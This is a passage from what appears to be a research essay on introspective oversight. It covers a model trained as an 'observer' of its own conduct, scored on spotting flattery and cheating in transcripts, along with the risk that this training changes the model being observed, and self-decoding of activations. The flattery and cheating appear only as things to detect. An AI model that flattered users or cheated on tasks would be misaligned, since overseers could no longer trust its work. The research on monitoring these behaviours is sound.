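*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) raises the same concern about a practical monitoring method. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role. They worried that this training would also change the assistant, so that the observer would learn to describe a version that no longer existed. On tests such as spotting flattery and cheating, the observer scored 0.907 on transcripts from the original assistant and 0.899 on transcripts from the changed one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The change therefore did little harm to the observer's scores, but the tests don't isolate cases where the two versions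 behave differently, which is where coupling would show.

Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647 on the original transcripts, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. However, another outside model scored 0.828 without that training, so the two larger models may have done badly for reasons unrelated to access.

### Behaviour, not activations

Guo and colleagues studied narrow tasks, with one kind of removable cue and a fixed form of explanation for each model. Their method also needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, it can score well by always predicting a refusal.

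The more important difference for self-decoding is that the model explains how its answers depend on its input and never receives an activation to describe. It could not learn what a direction in its activation space means by running the question again. On the hint task, the correct explanation always depends on what a model would do, so training encourages the model to draw on its own behaviour. An activation oracle's training questions are mostly about the content of a text, so they do not encourage this.

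Researchers could look for coupling in decoders too, because a self-decoder also becomes different from its target model during training. They would need to find directions that respond to different inputs in the trained decoder than in the original model, then ask the decoder to describe them. If the descriptions fitted the new responses, even though the decoder was trained only on labels for the old ones, they would be following changes in the decoder itself.
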